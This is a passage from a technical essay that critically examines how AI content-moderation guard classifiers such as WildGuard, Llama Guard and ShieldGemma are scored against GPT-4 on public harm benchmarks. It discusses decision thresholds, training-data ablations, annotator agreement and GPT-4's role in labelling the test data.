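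The higher score comes from the smaller, human-labelled version of the test set. The additional prompts in the full set probably explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. The precision and recall above imply that the guard caught about 170 of about 362 toxic prompts and raised about 80 false alarms. If it caught the same 170 in the smaller set, it would score 61.6 only if it raised about 20 false alarms there. The other 60 would then have to be among the additional prompts, which Perspective API had rated innocuous and which should be the easiest to classify correctly.

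About eight of those 60 flags could be correct if Perspective API missed toxic prompts at the same rate as in a trial, where it missed one of 48. It seems more likely that Llama Guard also caught more toxic prompts in Rao and colleagues' run. With 80 false alarms, it would have needed to catch about 197 instead of 170. A different policy in the input or a different release of the labels could have raised that number. Sreedhar and colleagues used release 1123.

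Whatever the cause, GPT-4's lead over Llama Guard on the smaller set depends on which paper the guard's score comes from. Rao and colleagues report 68.3 for GPT-4, which is 6.7 points above their own score for Llama Guard and 13 points above the one in *CantTalkAboutThis*.

Llama Guard 3 has an even larger discrepancy on the OpenAI set. The GuardReasoner paper lists an F1 of 79.7. Mendu and colleagues measured 66 to 70 but don't specify which size of the guard they used. The 1-billion-parameter version flags far more than the 8-billion one, so using it could explain their high false-alarm rates.

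### The threshold

A fixed threshold can be badly suited to a benchmark. Rao and colleagues measured an F1 of 25.4 for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat, but Inan and colleagues had measured an AUPRC of 0.588. The service must therefore have ranked toxic prompts fairly well but used a threshold far too high for that benchmark.

One can calculate how much a better threshold would have helped. If F1 never exceeds some value f, then precision at recall R can't exceed

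fR / (2R − f)

or 1, whichever is lower. (At very low recall the limit is always 1.) The area under this limit is the highest AUPRC possible for that f. For f = 0.254, the area is only 0.32. It reaches 0.588 when f is about 0.46, so the service must have had an F1 of at least 46 at some threshold. The two figures come from different papers, possibly with different versions of the test set, so the bound is approximate. Still, an improvement of around 20 points from the threshold alone is much larger than most gaps between classifiers.

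F1 on ToxicChat is especially sensitive to the threshold because so few of its prompts are toxic. For a classifier with 90% recall, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% lowers F1 by about 3.5 points at ToxicChat's base rate, but by only 0.4 points at that of BeaverTails. WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on ToxicChat is 2.5 points, which is smaller than that 3.5-point drop.

The main comparison in *ShieldGemma* mixes two kinds of threshold. The paper reports that its 9B guard beats WildGuard by 4.3% and GPT-4 by 6.4% in F1. These figures are differences in F1 points between averages over two public benchmarks (first three rows of this table).

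| Classifier and source of its score | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B, best threshold | 82.1 | 69.4 | 75.8 |
| WildGuard, fixed output | 72.1 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4, fixed output | 70.5 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, GuardReasoner test | 78.6 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4, GuardReasoner test | 81.4 | 69.8 | 75.6 |

ShieldGemma's lead over WildGuard comes entirely from the OpenAI set, where it is 10 points ahead, while on ToxicChat it is 1.4 points behind. Its lead over GPT-4 is also smaller on ToxicChat, at 1.1 points compared with 11.6 on the OpenAI set.

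ShieldGemma had two advantages on the OpenAI set. Its developers scored it at the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data, and they gave it the dataset's own harm definitions. The scores for WildGuard and GPT-4 are identical to the fixed-output scores that Rao and colleagues had published a month earlier. WildGuard can't take a policy as input, and GPT-4 had answered a question that named no harm categories. (On its own test data, the ShieldGemma team ran a different release of GPT-4 with its own policy questions, so the GPT-4 row in its results table combines two releases and two instructions.)

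The GuardReasoner test offers a rough check, because its score for ShieldGemma 9B presumably comes from the guard's plain Yes or No answers. With that score, ShieldGemma's lead over WildGuard shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.8, and GPT-4's score in the same test is 2.4 points higher than ShieldGemma's. ShieldGemma's original lead over GPT-4 therefore depends on an unusually low score for GPT-4 as well as on ShieldGemma's threshold. The comparison with the first Llama Guard is sounder in this respect, because ShieldGemma 9B leads it by 10.8 points on the same two benchmarks in AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold.

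A similar adjustment was technically possible for WildGuard. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives probabilities for WildGuard and eight other guards from the scores that the models assign to their label words. Several of the guards, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Confidence matched accuracy much more closely on some benchmarks than on others. WildGuard's calibration error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on the OpenAI set, while Llama Guard's was 9.0% on the OpenAI set and 68.1% on HarmBench prompts. A score of 0.9 can therefore correspond to very different levels of accuracy on different kinds of text, and a threshold chosen on one benchmark may be wrong for another.

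Guard developers have begun to set thresholds more finely. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, calibrates one threshold for prompts and another for responses in each harm category. These thresholds range from 10% to 99%. A company could do the same if it had enough labelled examples of its own traffic in each category.

An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the messages, so a fair test should also set it in advance. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this for a related task, detecting text that tries to hijack a model's instructions. It picks each detector's threshold on separate validation data and keeps it fixed in every test, including those on unfamiliar data. The detectors that ranked attacks best overall were not always the best when few false alarms were allowed. If harm classifiers behave similarly, a high AUPRC doesn't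 guarantee good results at the strict false-alarm limits of a busy chatbot.

### What WildGuard learned from each part of its training data

WildGuard's developers retrained it several times, leaving out one part of the training data each time. The table shows F1 on prompts, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Training data | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, direct | WildGuardTest, adversarial |
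|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 72.1 | 98.9 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| Without real users' prompts | 60.5 | 69.8 | 100 | 92.2 | 84.6 |
| Without direct synthetic prompts | 75.3 | 73.5 | 79.3 | 93.4 | 85.7 |
| Without adversarial synthetic prompts | 71.1 | 75.3 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4, no training for the task | 68.3 | 70.5 | 100 | 93.4 | 81.6 |

Real users' prompts make up only 1,888 of WildGuard's 86,759 training examples, or 2%, but removing them lowered its score on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, from 2.5 points above GPT-4's to 7.8 below. Some of these prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from LMSYS, which also hosted the chatbot demo where ToxicChat's prompts originated. ToxicChat is therefore more similar to WildGuard's training data than it appears, and WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on that benchmark depends on a small amount of similar data.

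Their labels weren't very good, because Rao and colleagues produced them with OpenAI's moderation service, which misses most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Perhaps WildGuard mainly learned what ordinary, harmless requests look like, which would reduce false alarms, but the published F1 scores aren't enough to confirm this.

When the direct synthetic prompts were removed from its training data, WildGuard gained 4.5 points on ToxicChat but lost 19.6 on HarmBench, which works out to missing 82 of the 239 harmful requests instead of 5. Developers who looked only at ToxicChat would have chosen this version, even though it misses about a third of direct requests for harmful help.

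WildGuard's best-known advantage, its lead over GPT-4 on adversarial prompts, depends on the adversarial synthetic prompts in its training data. Without them, its F1 on adversarial prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, going from 3.9 points above GPT-4 to 4.5 below. This supports the suspicion that the lead came from training on the same kind of prompts as the test. On direct prompts, however, WildGuard did slightly better without the matching training data.

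Learning to judge prompts apparently helps a guard classifier judge responses too. Leaving out the training prompts written by human annotators, none of which came with a response, lowered the average F1 on public response benchmarks from 82.4 to 76.4. A version trained only to judge responses also scored 76.4.

The reverse doesn't seem to hold. Rao and colleagues conclude that training on all three tasks together beats training on each separately, with one exception for refusals. But in their detailed results, the version trained only on prompts averages 87.0 on the public prompt benchmarks, compared with 86.1 for the released model. The summary table lists the prompt-only version at 86.0, which doesn't match its five individual scores.

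These results presumably come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Changing the base model moved the ToxicChat score by at most 3 points, which is a reasonable guide to the variation to expect, and the losses of 8 to 20 points are much larger.

### Training on the target data

The most direct way to change the training mix is to add examples from the material the guard will judge. Inan and colleagues did this by training Llama Guard and Llama 2, the general model it is built on, with 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training half. Llama Guard needed only 20% to match Llama 2 trained on all of it, and Llama Guard did better when both had the same amount of data.

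That 20% is about 1,000 prompts, of which only about 70 would be toxic. Llama Guard's earlier training on Meta's policy therefore reduced the number of labelled prompts needed by about 4,000, even though ToxicChat defines harm differently. Before this extra training, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat, while Llama 2 produced only malformed answers, which the team scored as zero.

Most comparisons with GPT-4 use the version of Llama Guard that Meta released, which did not get this extra training. Operators would often learn more from comparing a frontier judge with a guard trained on a thousand or so labelled examples of their own traffic. The small Toxic Chat T5 gives some idea of what full training on the target data can do, since its ToxicChat score in GuardBench was slightly above the one OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.

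## Checks on the human labels

A benchmark score measures how often a classifier agrees with the benchmark's labels, so a classifier is marked wrong when it classifies a mislabelled prompt correctly. WildGuard leads GPT-4 by only 20 prompts on WildGuardTest, and a few dozen wrong labels could produce or hide a lead that small if they favoured one of the two models.

### How often annotators agree

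The simplest check is to have several people label the same items and count how often they agree. But the raw share is misleading when most items are safe. Two annotators who each flagged a random 7% of prompts would still agree on 87% of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, like the Cohen's kappa in Hu's label check, but also works with more than two annotators:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. C is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often annotators use each label. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

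For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues recruited annotators on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. Three annotators labelled each item, with a kappa of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusals. The table converts between kappa and raw agreement for three benchmarks. The calculated values assume that individual annotators chose "unsafe" (or "refusal") about as often as it appears in the final labels.

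| Labels | Unsafe (or refusal) | Expected by chance | Two annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompt harm | 46% | 50% | about 78% (calculated) | 0.55 |
| WildGuardTest, response harm | 17% | 72% | about 86% (calculated) | 0.50 |
| WildGuardTest, refusals | 34% | 55% | about 88% (calculated) | 0.72 |
| ToxicChat, trial round | 7% | 87% | 96% | about 0.71 (calculated) |
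| BeaverTails | 55% | 51% | 82% | about 0.64 (calculated) |

Two WildGuardTest annotators would therefore disagree on more than one in five prompts. Rao and colleagues took the majority vote of the three annotators, which removes much of this noise. They also dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. All three could differ because they were allowed to answer "unsure".

As a rough estimate, about 80 wrong labels survive the vote. This assumes that each annotator makes independent mistakes on 13% of prompts, in which case pairs agree about 78% of the time and at least two of the three annotators are wrong on 4% to 5% of prompts. The real number could be higher, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult prompts, or lower, because the researchers later corrected some labels. Some prompts may have no right answer.

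Eighty wrong labels would probably not overturn a 20-prompt lead if the errors were unrelated to either classifier, since they would lower both scores by about the same amount. Labels biased towards one classifier's judgments are a bigger problem, and GPT-4 took part in the labelling.

### GPT-4 as labeller and rival

After the vote, Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the whole test set and inspected by hand the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it gives GPT-4 an advantage. Because there are only two labels, any correction changes the label to GPT-4's. If GPT-4 and the annotators made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the item, even if WildGuard had classified it correctly.

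The paper doesn't give the number of labels that changed. GPT-4's published F1 of 87.9 implies that it still disagreed with roughly 200 of the final prompt labels, so the reviewers didn't just accept its verdicts. But changing even 20 labels to match GPT-4's verdicts would have raised its F1 by about a point, as much as WildGuard's lead. WildGuard would have gained from some of the same changes, so the net effect was probably smaller. If anything, the review makes WildGuard's lead on prompts look too small and GPT-4's leads on refusals and WildGuardTest responses look too large.

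GPT-4 also helped label WildGuard's training data. The team told several language models either to comply with a prompt or to refuse it, had GPT-4 label the results for all three tasks, and recategorised items whose labels didn't match the intended ones. GPT-4 also labelled 9,491 prompts from older collections written by human annotators. To check GPT-4's labels, the team had people label 500 items. Its labels matched the majority vote 92% of the time for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

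Rao and colleagues took these results to confirm that the labels were of high quality. The 82% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a program that called every response safe would agree with 83% of the labels in WildGuardTest. The training data may contain a larger share of harmful responses than WildGuardTest, which would make 82% more impressive, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 500 items were harmful.

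Training on GPT-4's labels makes WildGuard's judgments more like GPT-4's, including the mistaken ones. Some similarity between their scores is therefore expected, and it's weaker evidence of WildGuard's quality than a tie between two independently built classifiers would be. Imitation can't easily explain WildGuard's lead on adversarial prompts, though. The team knew what each disguised prompt had originally asked for, and WildGuard may have learned from that.

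It remains unclear how the two classifiers would rank on labels that GPT-4 had played no part in. The team could have avoided much of the problem by reviewing every item on which either classifier disagreed with the vote, without telling the reviewers which classifier gave which label.

### Labels in the older benchmarks

Four of ToxicChat's authors labelled the same 720 prompts in a trial round and agreed 96.11% of the time. If this figure is an average over pairs of annotators, an average pair disagreed on about 28 prompts, and only 52 of the 720 were toxic. Agreement measured by kappa is still higher than for the prompt harm labels in WildGuardTest.

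In the main round, two annotators saw each prompt, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed. If the annotators disagreed as often as they did in the trial, they would have initially disagreed on about 200 prompts in the test half. WildGuard's 2.5-point lead over GPT-4 on ToxicChat corresponds to about 20 prompts, so it could have disappeared if those discussions had gone slightly differently.

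Lin and colleagues also used GPT-4 to recheck the prompts labelled non-toxic for any toxic ones that the annotators had missed. They didn't use it to look for prompts wrongly labelled toxic, so the recheck could only add toxic labels that GPT-4 agreed with. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, but later versions may share many of its judgments.

For the OpenAI Moderation set, Markov and colleagues describe a stricter procedure, developed for OpenAI's labelling in general. They wrote detailed instructions with many borderline examples, and met regularly to discuss cases where annotators and in-house auditors disagreed. They distrusted raw agreement because annotators can agree by chance, which kappa corrects for. In each harm category, the auditors rechecked 10 texts that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 that a model had given a probability above 50%. The team then computed the annotators'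 F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

OpenAI's researchers also looked for mistakes in their training data by splitting it in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other. They audited the examples where the score and the human label disagreed, and if over 30% were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all of them. Some of the remaining disputes are about context. OpenAI's policy counts "I will kill you" as violence, for example, though the sentence may be harmless in a novel.

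Of the three, BeaverTails has the most open disagreement between labelers. Ji and colleagues report 82% agreement between crowdworkers. At that rate, two crowdworkers would disagree on about 540 of the 3,021 pairs that Rao and colleagues sampled.

### GuardReasoner's corrected labels

Liu and colleagues tested how much label errors affect scores. They sampled items that GuardReasoner 8B had got wrong according to the original labels, and three annotators with master's degrees in technical subjects relabelled them. The annotators agreed on 93.8% of the items, and a majority vote settled the rest. The table shows F1 with the original and corrected labels.

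| Benchmark or task | GuardReasoner 8B | Frontier judge | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 78.8 → 90.0 | GPT-4o, step by step: 73.4 → 77.9 | 53.1 → 54.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.0 → 83.4 | GPT-4o, step by step: 76.8 → 77.8 | 79.7 → 77.7 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 89.2 → 94.2 | GPT-4o, step by step: 82.8 → 87.3 | 76.2 → 78.6 |
| All prompt benchmarks | 81.1 → 89.9 | GPT-4o, step by step: 78.0 → 81.3 | 68.5 → 69.4 |
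| All response benchmarks | 81.2 → 87.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 77.0 → 80.5 | 65.0 → 66.9 |
| Refusals | 90.0 → 96.1 | GPT-4: 90.3 → 90.5 | 56.3 → 60.8 |

Two rankings change. GuardReasoner goes from last to first of the three on the OpenAI set. On refusals, it goes from just behind GPT-4 to more than 5 points ahead. Its lead over GPT-4o on prompts overall grows from 3 points to almost 9.

These gains are a poor guide to GuardReasoner's real accuracy, because the relabelling could only help it. The annotators reviewed only the items where it disagreed with the original label, not those where it agreed with a wrong one. They also saw its verdict and explanation while they decided, which may have persuaded them in doubtful cases. Liu and colleagues present the gains as evidence that the explanations help people find mislabelled data. That may well be true, but a fair ranking would require annotators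 to relabel a random sample without seeing any model's output.

Changes in the other models' scores give some idea of which corrections are sound. On WildGuardTest prompts, the corrections raised GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points and GuardReasoner's by 5.1, so GPT-4o had often given the corrected label too. The two models aren't independent, though, since GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that GuardReasoner was trained on. By calculation, the annotators changed roughly 80 labels there, about the same as the estimate from annotator disagreement. On the OpenAI set, GuardReasoner gained 11 points and GPT-4o only one, while Llama Guard 3 lost two, so many of those corrections probably replaced OpenAI's standard for harm with GuardReasoner's.

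The paper has no corrected scores for WildGuard or most of the other classifiers, so the full ranking can't be redone. The labels can still change a score by several points, which is more than the typical gap between WildGuard and GPT-4. Label errors may also matter more as classifiers improve. In Hu's check, GPT-5.5 matched 94% of benchmark labels outside the Ethics benchmark, while two WildGuardTest annotators agree on only about 78% of prompts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the items differ and a final label is more stable than one person's opinion. But when a classifier matches that many labels, a large part of its remaining "errors" could be disputes about the labels.

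### Guards as judges of refusals and garbled text

Researchers also use guards to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, which exposes the guards to text that ordinary benchmarks leave out. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared several automatic judges on 500 items. Of these, 400 were responses from WildGuardTest with their existing human labels. Half were labelled harmful, and the team described the harmless half as refusals. The other 100 were garbled outputs, which the team counted as safe by rule. The F1 scores without garbled text are calculated from the published counts.

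| Guard | Harmful responses caught (of 200) | Refusals flagged (of 200) | Garbled outputs flagged (of 100) | F1 without garbled text | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 137 | 5 | 71 | 80 | 66 |
| HarmBench classifier, 13B | 160 | 56 | 13 | 77 | 75 |
| HarmBench classifier, 7B | 137 | 22 | 13 | 76 | 74 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 111 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 67 |

WildGuard is the best of the four on ordinary responses and the worst once the garbled text is included. The ordinary responses come from WildGuard's own test set, which gives it an advantage. Llama Guard 3 also had less information, because the team gave it only the response but gave WildGuard the prompt as well. A filter that blocks garbled text does little damage, but a researcher who counts garbled text as harmful answers will overstate how dangerous a model is.

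To solve this, the team screened out gibberish and obvious cases with simple rules and used WildGuard only for borderline responses. This combination flagged none of the 100 garbled outputs and raised F1 to 78. The zero was almost guaranteed, however, because the team had picked those outputs with the same gibberish detector at the same confidence threshold. When people later reviewed 58 responses that the combination had flagged from one modified model, 52 were gibberish. The rules also made performance on refusals worse, increasing the number flagged from 5 to 26.

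Wertheizer and colleagues then checked the combination's verdicts by hand on 2,020 responses from each of five unmodified chat models, overturning wrong flags and adding harmful responses it had missed. For Mistral, the share of harmful responses barely changed, from 36.6% to 36.0%. For the other four models, where the automatic figure was below 5%, the review reduced it by 31% to 44%. Vicuna's count, for example, fell from about 96 responses to 58. Part of the reduction reflects a different definition of harm, since the reviewers cleared responses that contained nothing an attacker could use, while WildGuard's policy also covers hateful language and misinformation. The 500-item comparison included no frontier judge, so it can't show whether GPT-4 or a newer model would make fewer of these mistakes.
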